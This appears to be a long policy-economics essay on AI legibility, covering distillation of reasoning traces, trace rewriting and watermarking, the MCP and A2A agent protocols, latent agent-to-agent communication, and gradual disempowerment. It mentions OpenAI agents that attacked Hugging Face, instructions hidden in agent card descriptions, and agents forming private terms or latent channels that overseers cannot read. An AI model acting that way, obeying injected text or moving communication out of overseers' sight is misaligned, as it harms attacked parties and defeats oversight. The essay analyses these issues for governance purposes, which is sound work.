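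Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to get Gemini to reveal its full reasoning. Google says it noticed the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning traces. It didn't name the culprit, but said companies and researchers around the world had made such attempts. In February, OpenAI complained to a congressional committee about Chinese distillation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September, describes an operation that had been trying to extract its models' "protected reasoning" since early July.

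Most of these figures come from companies that want action against distillation. Anthropic supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and argues that distillation strengthens the case for them. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic had pressed the US government to act, although OpenAI's president thought technology could also solve the problem. The accused have an interest too. In Chen and Zhang (2026), *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, a former research director at the Chinese AI company SenseTime calls distillation a common industry technique and the accusations an attempt to hold China back.

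It is much harder to say how much the copying helped. CNAS cites an estimate that the first 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, and says each lab's share would be "orders of magnitude" larger than the roughly 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples thought to have gone into DeepSeek's R1. An equal split would give each lab only about 8 to 21 times as much. DeepSeek had about 1% of the exchanges, so if they were all about equally long, it collected only 1.4 to 3.6 billion tokens.

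CNAS acknowledges that nobody outside these labs can measure the effect directly, because that would require training the same model twice, with and without the copied data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. It reasons instead that companies in such a competitive market wouldn't keep paying for something that didn't work. That is a good reason to believe the copying helps, but it doesn't show how much. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) makes the same point about the later disclosures, including a September advisory from US agencies.

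CNAS writes from a national security perspective. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that also supports AI safety research, funded its report. CNAS recommends sanctions and defines "adversarial distillation" as only copying done for a foreign adversary. An American start-up that copied Claude's reasoning wouldn't meet that definition, but Anthropic would have the same commercial reason to stop it.

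### From full reasoning to summaries

When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it hid the raw chain of thought and showed users a summary written by a model. OpenAI cited user experience, competitive advantage and keeping the raw text useful for monitoring. It didn't want to train the chain of thought to follow its content policies, or to show users a chain of thought that hadn't been trained that way.

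Competitors briefly showed more of their models' reasoning. Google's first thinking model, an experimental version of Gemini, displayed its reasoning in December 2024. DeepSeek's R1 followed in January 2025 with full reasoning, public weights and a licence that let anyone train other models on its outputs. In February, OpenAI made its reasoning summaries more detailed, and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking visible. Anthropic called this a research preview and warned that people could study the visible thoughts to get around Claude's safeguards.

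The open period lasted only a few months. In May 2025 Google replaced the raw text with summaries, which it presented as a clearer format, and developers complained that they could no longer see where their instructions had gone wrong. The same month, Anthropic began summarising long reasoning in its Claude 4 models to prevent misuse. Anthropic said only about 5% of thought processes were long enough to need it, and customers who wanted the raw text could ask its sales team. *Beyond Training* found that some exceptions remained in Anthropic's settings and Google's console.

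Many applications now receive reasoning they can't read. *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026) explains that the servers behind some models send the customer's software an encrypted copy of the raw chain of thought, and only the developer has the key. The customer's software stores the copy and sends it back with the next request so the model can continue from where it stopped.

OpenAI's explanation has also changed since 2024, when it openly mentioned competitive advantage. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, presents protecting exact reasoning traces mainly as a matter of cyber safety, because a copied model could gain hacking skills without the original's safeguards. According to O'Shei, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra in OpenAI's internal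 tests. OpenAI also reportedly bans between thousands and tens of thousands of accounts a week over distillation. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) is among the research showing that such protection is imperfect.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) on adversarial distillation also makes the safety argument, and says companies typically obscure full chains of thought. The forum represents companies that sell closed models, and The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying* reports that three of them use it to share information about copying. The risk the brief describes is real, since a student model can learn to write harmful code without learning to refuse. But hiding chains of thought would benefit developers commercially even if every copier were harmless,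 so a developer's decision to do it is little evidence of how much it worries about safety.

Defences against copying also hinder honest customers. The forum concedes in its brief that every technique it lists also has benign uses. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described a trade-off between preventing misuse and making AI products easy to use. O’Shei objects that customers pay for the hidden tokens and need to see them to notice an agent going wrong before it does something destructive.

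### Traces that teach the wrong lesson

A developer could keep showing its reasoning if the text were less useful for training. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, had a second model rewrite the teacher's reasoning before anyone saw it. A good rewrite has to meet two conditions:

accuracy(student, original traces) − accuracy(student, rewritten traces) > δ

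accuracy(teacher) − accuracy(teacher, after rewriting) ≤ ε

The first requires the student to perform much worse (δ is large), and the second allows the teacher's answers to get only slightly worse (ε is small). The text must also stay fluent, or a copier would notice and filter it out.

Their best method automated the search for rewriting instructions. One model proposed instructions, the researchers trained small test student models on the resulting traces, and the first model used the results to propose better instructions. On two sets of mathematics problems, the rewriting cut students' accuracy by up to 61.3%, to below 20%. More capable students lost more, apparently because they learned the faulty reasoning better. Paraphrasing the traces before training on them made the damage worse.

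Ma and colleagues also used rewriting to mark traces. They planted a secret association in 10% of them, so that a model trained on them would give a telltale response to a particular prompt. A handful of test questions usually exposed a copied model, with almost no false alarms. This deters copying without teaching the student model bad reasoning, but only if the developer can act on the proof.

The experiments used small models. The teacher had 7 billion weights, and the students had about 3 billion or fewer in the main tests of whether rewriting spoils copying. The method might also work less well on students unlike those used in the search, and the researchers tested mainly the standard form of distillation. Rewriting made the teacher's answers more accurate, by about 3% on one set of problems and 22% on the other, because the rewriting model corrected the teacher's mistakes. But the rewriting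 model had about 120 billion weights. A leading developer has no rewriter so much stronger than its own best model, and it would have to pay to run a second model on every reply.

A reasoning trace rewritten to mislead a student model can also mislead an honest reader, whereas a summary leaves things out. Suppose an engineer wants to know why an agent miscalculated an invoice. The original reasoning may show that the agent applied a discount twice. The rewritten version may give the correct total, supported by plausible steps the agent never took, so the engineer can't see the mistake or how it happened.

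There may be no way to rewrite a model's reasoning trace that prevents copying and fully preserves the meaning. Ma and colleagues describe a gentler method, from Ding and colleagues, that removes the model's remarks to itself and puts each conclusion before the steps that support it. This method preserved the meaning better but did less to stop copying. If a person can learn from a trace how the model solved a problem, another model probably can too.

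Customers also can't easily tell a rewritten trace from an original. Google says it has defences that can reduce a student model's performance, and Anthropic is working on safeguards that make outputs less useful for distillation without making Claude worse for legitimate customers. Neither description makes clear whether these measures change the reasoning customers see. A developer that rewrites traces should at least label them and keep the originals for investigating failures. Otherwise, customers will have good reason to distrust unaltered traces too.

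### Trade secrets, gaming and embarrassment

Companies kept their methods secret long before anyone could distil a language model. In 2016 Eric Loomis challenged his prison sentence in Wisconsin, partly because the judge had seen a COMPAS risk score whose method was a trade secret. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence but required warnings about the tool's limits. Secrecy was commercially valuable to the tool's maker even though a simple public rule could predict about as well, as Rudin has shown.

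A second argument is that people will game a rule once they know it. A website owner who knew Google's exact ranking formula could improve a page's score without improving the page. Fraud detection and safety filters have the same weakness.

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of Oxford, with Chris Russell, replied to both arguments in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). A lender can give an applicant a counterfactual explanation, such as the income that would have secured the loan, and keep the rest of its model private. Someone who collected enough of these explanations could start to reconstruct a simple model, but a lender can limit how many it gives each person. Protecting trade secrets therefore rarely justifies giving people no explanation.

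The risk that people will game a system is also a weaker reason for secrecy than it sounds. Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg argued in 2019 that it justifies secrecy only when people can easily change what the system measures, and when doing so makes the decision wrong. An applicant who earns more to qualify for a loan is more likely to repay it. But if the system favours people who apply from expensive phones, an applicant could borrow one without becoming any more likely to repay. A lender might reasonably keep the phone rule secret, but it would do better to stop using it.

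These replies make a good case for explaining individual decisions to the people affected, but a much weaker one for publishing a raw chain of thought. A counterfactual reveals one small fact about a decision, whereas a reasoning trace demonstrates the skill that the developer is selling.

Secrecy also helps a company avoid criticism and lawsuits. A model's raw reasoning can contain offensive remarks, private information or evidence that the model cheated, any of which could be reported in the press or used in court. This motive is hard to measure because no company gives it as a reason. It is probably a stronger motive for hiding facts such as where training data came from, since publishing them helps critics and copyright lawyers at least as much as it helps customers.

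### What companies publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The third edition came out in December 2025.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
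| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |
| xAI | – | – | 14 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

The average score rose by 21 points and then lost most of that gain. Part of the fall reflects tougher questions and a different set of companies, but Meta's and Mistral's scores fell much further than the average. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. The researchers suggest that the big developers do enough to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but have little reason to aim for a high one.

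IBM's score of 95 on the index shows that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business. IBM sells mostly to other companies, which may value the documentation, and it has less to lose from being copied because it isn't competing to have the most capable chatbot. The index doesn't measure whether a design is legible. A company could score well by documenting a model whose reasoning nobody can follow, and OpenAI's engineers can read their models' chains of thought even though the company scored lower.

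### Hidden is better than unreadable

When a developer hides a model's readable reasoning from customers, its own staff and monitors can still use it, but they lose that text if the model moves to latent reasoning. Secrecy could lead to that move, because customers who see only summaries may not notice the change. A second model writes the summaries, and it could keep producing fluent English after the reasoning had turned into shorthand or omitted its most important steps.

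Hiding a model's chain of thought from users can help keep it readable. If developers couldn't hide it from rivals who could copy it, they might protect their secrets by switching to latent reasoning, which isn't written out as text. Korbak and colleagues also warned about pressure to train a model's reasoning to look good to users, and hiding the reasoning spares developers that pressure.

Suppose readable reasoning saves a developer $60 million a year in debugging and monitoring. Customers would pay another $10 million to see it, but showing it would lose the developer $40 million in business to copies. The table uses these invented figures to give the yearly gain or loss compared with an unreadable design.

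| Design | If readable reasoning costs $30 million in performance | If it costs $65 million |
|---|---|---|
| Readable and shown | $0 | −$35 million |
| Readable and hidden | +$30 million | −$5 million |
| Readable and shown, with no risk of copying | +$40 million | +$5 million |

If the performance loss is the smaller one, the readable design is worth keeping only because the developer can hide the reasoning. If it is the larger one, the developer drops the design whether or not it can hide the reasoning, though it would have kept it if customers could have seen the reasoning without rivals copying it. Secrecy therefore weakens the market incentive to keep designs readable, because the developer loses the $10 million that customers would pay to see the reasoning. This matters only when the decision is close, and customers have so far shown little willingness to pay for legibility. The developer's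 own use of the text is worth more, and hiding the text from others doesn't reduce that value.

The greater danger is that the developer becomes the only one who can tell whether its system is still readable. OpenAI itself announced that GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor. A less candid developer could keep such a change to itself, and its customers would go on reading the same tidy summaries.

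A developer can keep its models' reasoning from rivals while still showing it to outside auditors. OpenAI let the investigators of the Hugging Face incident read about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought. Muennighoff and colleagues trained their model on only 1,000 examples, so even a sample that small may not be safe to publish. But a developer can require auditors to work on its premises and sign a contract not to train on the material. Fear of distillation is therefore a poor reason to refuse a few independent auditors, although it is a good reason to withhold raw reasoning from anonymous accounts.

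## Whether connecting AI agents keeps their messages readable

A developer can hide its model's reasoning from competitors, but its agents still have to exchange messages with other companies' software. The software on both sides has to process those messages, so companies have a reason to keep them readable even if no customer pays extra for it.

### Why agents need a common format

Without a common format, engineers have to build a separate connection between each AI application and each tool. *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) gives the example of 10 AI applications and 100 tools, which could need 1,000 connections. If all of them use one format, engineers adapt each of the 110 programs only once.

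Text is the easy choice for messages between agents because every language model already reads and writes it, so a company doesn't need to know which model its supplier's agent runs on. The messages usually contain structured text, which labels each piece of information. In JSON, the most common format, `"location": "New York"` is a label followed by its value. An ordinary program can check the label, and a person can read both parts.

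The numbers inside a model are much harder to share, because each model stores its calculations in its own way. *Vision Wormhole* (2026) describes several systems that train a translator to convert one model's numbers into another's. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026) reports that experiments with such transfers have had both positive and negative results. Connecting 20 different models directly would take 20 × 19 = 380 one-way translators, and replacing one model would make 38 of them obsolete. A common intermediate format would reduce the total to 40, but competitors would first have to agree on one.

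### A weather request in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects AI applications to tools and data. In an example from Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), an application requests a list of tools from a weather service. The list includes `get_weather`, with a description in English and a note that it needs a city name or zip code. The model chooses this tool, and the application sends the tool's name with the location "New York". The service sends back the weather, 72°F and partly cloudy.

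A person can read all of this, but other MCP messages are less clear. MCP sends images and sound as long strings of characters that software has to decode. A service that needs more information can also send a string called `requestState`, which the application returns with its next message. In the documentation's example, the string decodes to the location, New York, but a service could encrypt its own. A shopping service might refer to a basket as `bsk_a1b2c3`, and only the service's records would show what the basket contains.

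Readable messages let people supervise the agent. The protocol recommends that a person be able to refuse any use of a tool, and that applications show the user what they are about to send. Plain-language errors also help the model correct its mistakes. If it tries to book a flight for a past date, the service can reply that the date must be in the future, and the model can try again.

### A weather request in Agent2Agent

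Google launched the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 so that one agent could give work to another. Each agent publishes an "agent card", a file that describes what the agent can do and how to reach it. In an example from the A2A specification, a client asks an agent, "What is the weather today?" The agent returns a completed task with a weather report attached, forecasting sun and a high of 75°F.

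| What a person might want to know | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| What the other side offers | Tool names, descriptions and required inputs | Agent card with a list of skills |
| The request | Tool name and inputs | Text, files or structured data |
| The result | Output or error message | Status of the task and the finished work |
| How the other side got the result | Not shown | Not shown |

A2A leaves out the reasoning on purpose. One of its guiding principles, "opaque execution", is that agents should be able to work together without sharing their thoughts, plans or tools. Ghumare (2026) adds in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for programmers, that the other agent's memory and model stay hidden too. The weather request doesn't name a city, so someone reading the exchange can't tell which city the agent looked up, or whether it looked anything up. This secrecy makes rivals more willing to connect their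 agents, because the agents can exchange readable messages without revealing how they work.

Programmers using A2A can send the same message as JSON or through gRPC, which packs it into a compact binary form that people can't read directly. Software can still decode it because a public file defines the format. Ghumare recommends gRPC for agents that run inside one cluster of computers. For debugging, he recommends the JSON version that works over ordinary web requests, because an engineer can test it by typing commands.

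### Who controls the formats and who uses them

Competitors now jointly oversee both protocols. In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the non-profit Linux Foundation. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* names Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block as the foundation's co-founders. A2A joined the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026. By then the foundation had grown from fewer than 40 members to more than 250, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon (Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026)).

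*The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* reports that programmers downloaded the two main MCP software kits about 656 million times in the 30 days to mid-November 2026. The official registry listed 64,935 MCP services, up from about 2,000 a year earlier. The download count exaggerates the number of users because automated systems download the same kit repeatedly. Downloads of the Python kit fell by 30% between August and September, then recovered more than half of the loss, and people leaving and coming back is unlikely to explain that change.

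A2A is smaller. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reported more than 150 supporters in April, and the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) gave the same figure in August. Supporters may not use the standard much, but some large companies do. Huawei, for example, has made A2A the standard way for its phone assistant to communicate with agents inside apps.

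A widely used format is hard to change. A2A's first stable version, completed in March 2026, broke software written for the previous one, and the official JavaScript kit took four months to support it. MCP now guarantees at least 12 months' notice before removing a feature (McCaffrey, 2026, *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*). This difficulty protects readable formats from faster, less readable rivals, but it would equally protect an unreadable format that became established first.

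### What happened to readable internet protocols

The early internet also used text to connect computers from different makers. Under the mail protocol SMTP, published in 1982, a computer starts a delivery by sending a line such as `MAIL FROM:<alice@example.com>`, and the other computer replies `250 OK`. Web browsers requested pages with lines like `GET /index.html`. Engineers could type these commands by hand to find out which computer had a fault.

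Readability probably helped these protocols spread, but it wasn't essential. SMTP beat X.400, a rival mail standard with a binary format, though X.400 was also more complicated. The domain name system, which finds the numeric address for a name like example.com, has used binary messages since the 1980s, and nearly every internet user depends on it.

The web moved to binary messages with HTTP/2 in 2015. Pages had grown to include dozens of files, and the old protocol could deliver only one at a time over each connection. HTTP/2 cuts files into numbered pieces called frames so that many files can share a connection. It also abbreviates common text, so the instruction GET takes a single byte.

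QUIC, which became an internet standard in 2021, encrypts much of what network operators used to see, including the packet numbers and acknowledgements they read in ordinary traffic to measure delays and lost data. Its designers wanted better privacy. They also wanted to stop network equipment from relying on visible details, because that reliance had made older protocols hard to change.

Software made traffic readable again for the people at each end of a connection. HTTP/2's public specification defines every kind of frame, so browser developer tools and the traffic analyser Wireshark can turn the binary back into text. With QUIC, anyone who controls the browser or server can save the encryption keys and use them to decrypt the traffic in Wireshark. Network operators don't have those keys, but they can estimate the delay from one optional bit in the standard that flips about once per round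 trip.

Engineers built these tools without a mandate because they had to repair their own systems. In HTTP/2, a type 1 frame always contains headers, so a decoder can label it correctly every time. AI developers have the same incentive, but they can't build a decoder this way because nobody has a specification for what the numbers inside a language model mean.

### Agents that exchange internal states

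Some experimental agents send those numbers to each other directly. Scribner (2026), in *What to know about neuralese, the secret language only AI understands*, reports that a July 2026 study found such agents about four times faster than agents using text. They also used 70.8 to 83.7% fewer tokens, and their accuracy was up to 14.6% higher. The study, *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), first appeared online in November 2025.

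Zou and colleagues organised agents in two ways. In one, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver worked in sequence. In the other, specialists in code, mathematics and science worked separately, and a fourth agent combined their results. All the agents in a team were copies of one open model with 3 to 14 billion weights. The nine benchmarks covered mathematics, science, medicine, common sense and programming.

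Each agent reasoned without writing, much as Coconut does, for up to 80 steps. The method needs no extra training. It converts the model's final list of numbers, h, into a suitable next input, e, with a fixed matrix:

e = hWₐ

The agent then passes on its cache, the numbers that attention stores at every layer for each token or step it didn't write out. The next agent adds this cache to its own and continues from there, and only the last agent writes text.

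The speed and token figures in Scribner's article match the averages in the paper. But the 14.6% is the average gain over a single model, and most of that gain came from using a team. Compared with teams that used text, the average gain was 2.8% for agents working in sequence and 4.6% for the specialists. These appear to be relative gains. In the published results, sequential teams of Qwen models scored on average about 8 percentage points higher than a single model and 1.5 points higher than a team using text.

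The results for an 8-billion-weight model on a 2024 mathematics competition show the same pattern:

| | One model | Team using text | Team using internal states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50.0% | 53.3% | 56.7% |
| Tokens written | 12,891 | 38,596 | 8,953 |
| Time per run | 421 seconds | 2,808 seconds | 688 seconds |

The competition has only 30 problems, so the two teams differed by one correct answer. The difference in speed is much larger and appeared on every benchmark.

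Zou and colleagues also built a "debug mode" that converts the agents' unwritten thoughts into text. The text is an after-the-fact explanation, since the agents don't need it to reach their answer.

### Between firms and inside one

Two companies would gain much less than this experiment suggests. The teams using text were slow largely because each agent wrote a long chain of thought and sent it to the next. Companies don't send each other their agents' chains of thought, and a weather report takes only a few tokens.

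Internal states are also bulky. In Qwen3-8B, one of the models Zou and colleagues used, the cache for a single token takes up

36 layers × 2,048 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 147 kilobytes

A 1,000-token message would therefore take up about 147 megabytes, compared with roughly 4 kilobytes as text. Chips in the same data centre can exchange that much data quickly, but sending millions of such messages over the internet would be expensive for companies.

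Companies also need readable messages as evidence of who made a mistake, for example when a shop's agent orders 100 lamps and the supplier's agent ships 1,000. They need to screen messages from strangers too. Ghumare describes attacks that hide instructions for an AI agent in an agent card's description. A filter can search text for such instructions, though it may miss some. Nobody has a dependable way to screen a cache, and accepting one would let a stranger write directly into the model's working memory.

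A company that runs both agents has few of these problems. It can use the same model for both, so it needs no translator, and it doesn't have to keep secrets from another company. A later experiment, *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), also used four copies of one model and had only the last one write text. Scribner notes that researchers have so far seen agents communicate this way only in controlled experiments, and Microsoft's draft code of conduct would forbid the company's own models from doing it. But the savings are large enough to tempt a developer that runs thousands of agents.

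Outside pressure to keep messages readable could also weaken if most companies rented their agents from the same few developers. A shop's agent and its supplier's agent might then be copies of the same model in the same data centre. The developer could let them exchange internal states and could give both companies a text summary.

The need to connect with other companies therefore gives developers the least reason to keep the most safety-relevant messages readable. The agents in the Hugging Face incident all worked inside OpenAI, and investigators relied on readable messages the agents had left for one another. No business partner needed to read those messages, so only OpenAI's own interest in debugging and monitoring its agents would have kept them readable.

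### What a readable message leaves out

Suppose a supplier's agent offers a shop lamps at $40 each. The shop can read the offer, but can't tell whether the agent looked up the standard price or raised it after working out that the shop was desperate. The agent's chain of thought might show the reason, but A2A doesn't require the supplier to share it. Even engineers with access to both systems may struggle to follow a task from start to finish. Ghumare points out that one request can pass through A2A to another agent and then through MCP to its tools, with separate records at each stage.

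Agents can also give ordinary words private meanings. In an experiment in *Neuralese in plain English* (Baronchelli, 2026), groups of ten agents played a guessing game with six objects that had no distinguishing features. The agents called the objects things like "red" and "green", although the agents had no information about colour. In a follow-up with 20 new groups, two agents from the same group used the same word for an object 63% of the time by the end. Agents from different groups did so 16% of the time, even after the researchers had matched the objects between groups to make agreement as high as possible.

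These agents needed names for objects that had no features to describe, so any names would have been arbitrary. They weren't trying to hide anything. The result shows that groups of agents can form their own conventions. It doesn't show that "red" would lose its usual meaning when agents discuss objects that have colours.

Baronchelli also found private terms in more realistic settings. In one simulated town, agents used "clean null" when a proper test of a claim had shown no effect. One agent then made `CLEAN_NULL` a result code in a grading tool. An overseer could easily read the code, but would have to know what qualified as a proper test in that tool to understand the result. Baronchelli recommends studying agents' words alongside their actions to learn what the words have come to mean.

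Private meanings probably develop most easily among agents that work together for a long time, usually inside one company. Structured formats can prevent some misunderstandings. In MCP, for example, a service can define `temperature` as a number in degrees Celsius. But A2A's agent cards describe an agent's skills only with names, tags and examples, so agents from two companies could still interpret the same skill differently.

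## The benefit to society that no firm is paid for

OpenAI read what its agents had written to work out why they attacked Hugging Face. Other developers that train models in similar ways can learn from the explanation, and so can the companies their agents might attack next, but none of them pays OpenAI to keep its agents readable. Gains like these make up the external benefit, E, which a firm ignores when it compares only its own benefit with its own cost.

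### Who shares in the benefit

Whether a firm can charge for a benefit depends on whether it can exclude people who don't pay. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) sorts goods by this property and by whether one person's use leaves less for others. Oil is a private good, because its owner can lock it up and each barrel can be burned only once. A satellite network is a club good, because many members can use it at once but the operator can exclude everyone else. A stable climate is a public good, because people can't use it up and nobody can exclude them from it. Markets tend to supply too little of a public good. Blomquist and colleagues think AI safety may have this problem, since a developer pays the whole cost of a safety measure but captures only part of the benefit.

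A firm can refuse to sell a legible AI system, so the system itself isn't a public good, but what people learn by reading it may be. One example is early warning of faults that many systems share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) adds that similar models may be bad at overseeing each other. The size of the problem is disputed, because some questions have one wrong answer that almost any model would be likely to give. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that the excess agreement can almost disappear, depending on which models and questions an analyst includes and how much agreement they expect from independent models.

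Who benefits from a warning depends on how widely it is shared. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced a process for reporting safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). A warning that stays inside the company is a private benefit. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* describes a March 2025 agreement under which member companies confidentially share vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, which makes those warnings a club good. The forum plans to try sharing with developers that aren't members. OpenAI also published six incidents under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Anyone can learn from those reports for free, so they are a public good.

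Knowledge that carries over to other systems follows a similar path. Blomquist and colleagues expect advances in interpretability to influence the whole field eventually, even if intellectual property rules delay this for a while. But *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that companies publish selectively and often have financial conflicts of interest. It cites a 2023 statement in which the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz falsely claimed that recent advances had resolved the "black box" problem. Lobbyists used the claim to argue against regulation. Some safety knowledge also makes models more capable, which gives companies and governments another reason to keep it secret.

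Legible AI decisions benefit the public as well as the individuals they affect. Suppose a city uses AI to assess claims for housing support, and a tenant discovers that it wrongly counted her sister's income. She can appeal and get her money. If the court forbids the city to count relatives' income, other tenants benefit without contributing to her legal costs. Voters can also judge the council that bought the system. All of this requires that people other than the developer can read the system's reasoning.

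It also takes people who can judge what they read. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) treats a society's ability to check AI outputs as a public good, which each person weakens slightly by letting AI do their thinking. Someone deciding whether to practise a skill considers its value to their own future, but not to everyone else who relies on the population to spot mistakes.

The broadest benefit of legible AI is that people can still correct institutions after AI has taken over much of the institutions' work. Everyone who lives under a government gains if people can still correct it, including those who never read its AI's reasoning. This is a public good, so no customer has much reason to pay for it.

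### A worked example

Suppose making a design legible costs a firm $10 million, and the benefits are worth $6 million to the firm and $8 million to other people. The total benefit is $14 million, so society would be $4 million better off with the legible design. The firm would be $4 million worse off, so it chooses the opaque one.

A payment of 4 for choosing legibility closes the gap, and so does a penalty of 4 for not choosing it.

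| Firm's gain or loss | No intervention | Payment of 4 | Penalty of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legible design | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| Opaque design | 0 | 0 | −4 |

In the last two columns, the firm does equally well whether or not it chooses a legible design, which is just enough for it to choose legibility. Taxpayers bear the cost of legibility under the payment, and the firm bears it under the penalty.

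The figure of 4 works only because the example gives the firm's costs and benefits. A regulator usually doesn't know them, and firms have reason to exaggerate the cost of legibility. If the regulator knows E, it can set the penalty at 8 instead. A second firm with the same benefits but a cost of 13 would then choose legibility, which is right for society because legibility is worth 14. A penalty of 4 would have been too low to change that firm's choice. A third firm with a cost of 16 would pay the penalty of 8, which is also right for society.

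Existing rules mostly don't give firms enough reason to provide this benefit. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI companies keep the private gains from their most advanced models but don't factor the costs of catastrophic risks into their decisions about scaling and release. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that when the harm to outsiders is large and hard for them to observe, disclosure alone won't restore a firm's incentive, so liability rules must. A payment or penalty also requires someone who can tell a legible design from one that only looks legible, which buyers struggle to do.

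### When customers get the savings

Competition can reduce the firm's own benefit of 6. Suppose the firm saves 1 a year on repairs for six years, and most of the cost of 10 is spent working out how to build the legible design. After two years, rivals copy the method cheaply and also save 1 a year. Price competition then passes the savings on to customers, so the first firm keeps only the 2 it saved before its rivals caught up.

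| | Firm's benefit (B) | Benefit to others (E) | Total | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps the savings | 6 | 8 | 14 | 4 |
| Customers get them after two years | 2 | 12 | 14 | 8 |

The savings still exist, but 4 of them have moved from B to E. Rivals' customers also gain, so legibility is worth more than 14 to society, even though the firm has less reason to develop it. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes the same problem with the tests researchers use to compare AI models. Whoever builds a good test pays for it, while regulators, customers and other researchers share most of the benefit.

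Once the industry has adopted the legible design, a firm that went back to an opaque system would lose the saving of 1 a year and still have to match its rivals' lower prices. Competition that passes savings on to customers therefore discourages firms from inventing a legible design more than from keeping one.

### How sensible replacements could add up

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of society without any AI system seizing power. It starts from the premise that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This gives people influence beyond their votes and consumer choices.

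AI could weaken that influence one replacement at a time. The city with the housing system might first replace its caseworkers, because the AI is faster and makes fewer mistakes. Then it might replace the staff who hear appeals, because they can't keep up with the number of decisions. Later it might use AI to draft the rules, which could grow so complicated that only another AI can apply them. Each step saves money or improves the service, and a mayor who refused would have to justify higher costs or worse service. But after the last step, no resident or official may understand the system well enough to change it.

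Kulveit and colleagues think the same thing could happen in the economy, culture and government at once, and that each loss would make the others worse. For example, people who earn less have less political influence, and so less power to protect their incomes. Companies and countries that held back could lose to those that didn't. At some point the loss might become irreversible.

Legibility would help with part of this, because residents could see that the housing system had started to favour cheap decisions over correct ones, and officials could still learn how it worked. Kulveit and colleagues recommend requiring AI systems or their outputs to be highly understandable, so that people can still navigate law, institutions and science without depending on AI.

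But understanding a decision doesn't give anyone the power to change it. A government that no longer needed its citizens' work or taxes could explain its decisions clearly and still ignore every complaint. People might also have far more text than they could read, and an institution that waited for them to read it would fall behind one that didn't. Legibility protects people's influence only where they still have the authority to change decisions, the time to understand them and some bargaining power.

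The argument may also understate how much people would resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the argument includes only feedback that worsens the loss of control. People also form movements and fight over new technology, and their resistance can slow or reverse a trend. *How to Count AIs* (2026) similarly points out that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

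These objections make a smooth slide into powerlessness less likely, but they don't rule it out. Kulveit and colleagues worry that votes will count for less when governments no longer depend on voters for anything else. Jedlička's objection also makes legibility more important, because people are more likely to resist in time if they can see what AI systems are doing in their institutions.

### Trusting experts nobody can read

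Patients let surgeons operate on them without knowing how a surgeon's brain reaches a decision. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) argues that society should treat AI in much the same way. Society has long controlled experts through exams, supervised practice, monitoring, liability, appeals and the power to take away a licence. On this view, demanding to understand an AI system's internals before using it holds AI to a standard that human experts have never had to meet.

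Their alternative, calibrated verification, has six conditions. Someone must approve the system for a specific use, check its outputs independently, monitor it after release and take responsibility for it. People affected must be able to appeal, and there must be a way to withdraw the system. Each condition scores 1 if it is present and well documented, and 0 otherwise. The overall score is the lowest of the six:

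VC = min(v₁, v₂, …, v₆)

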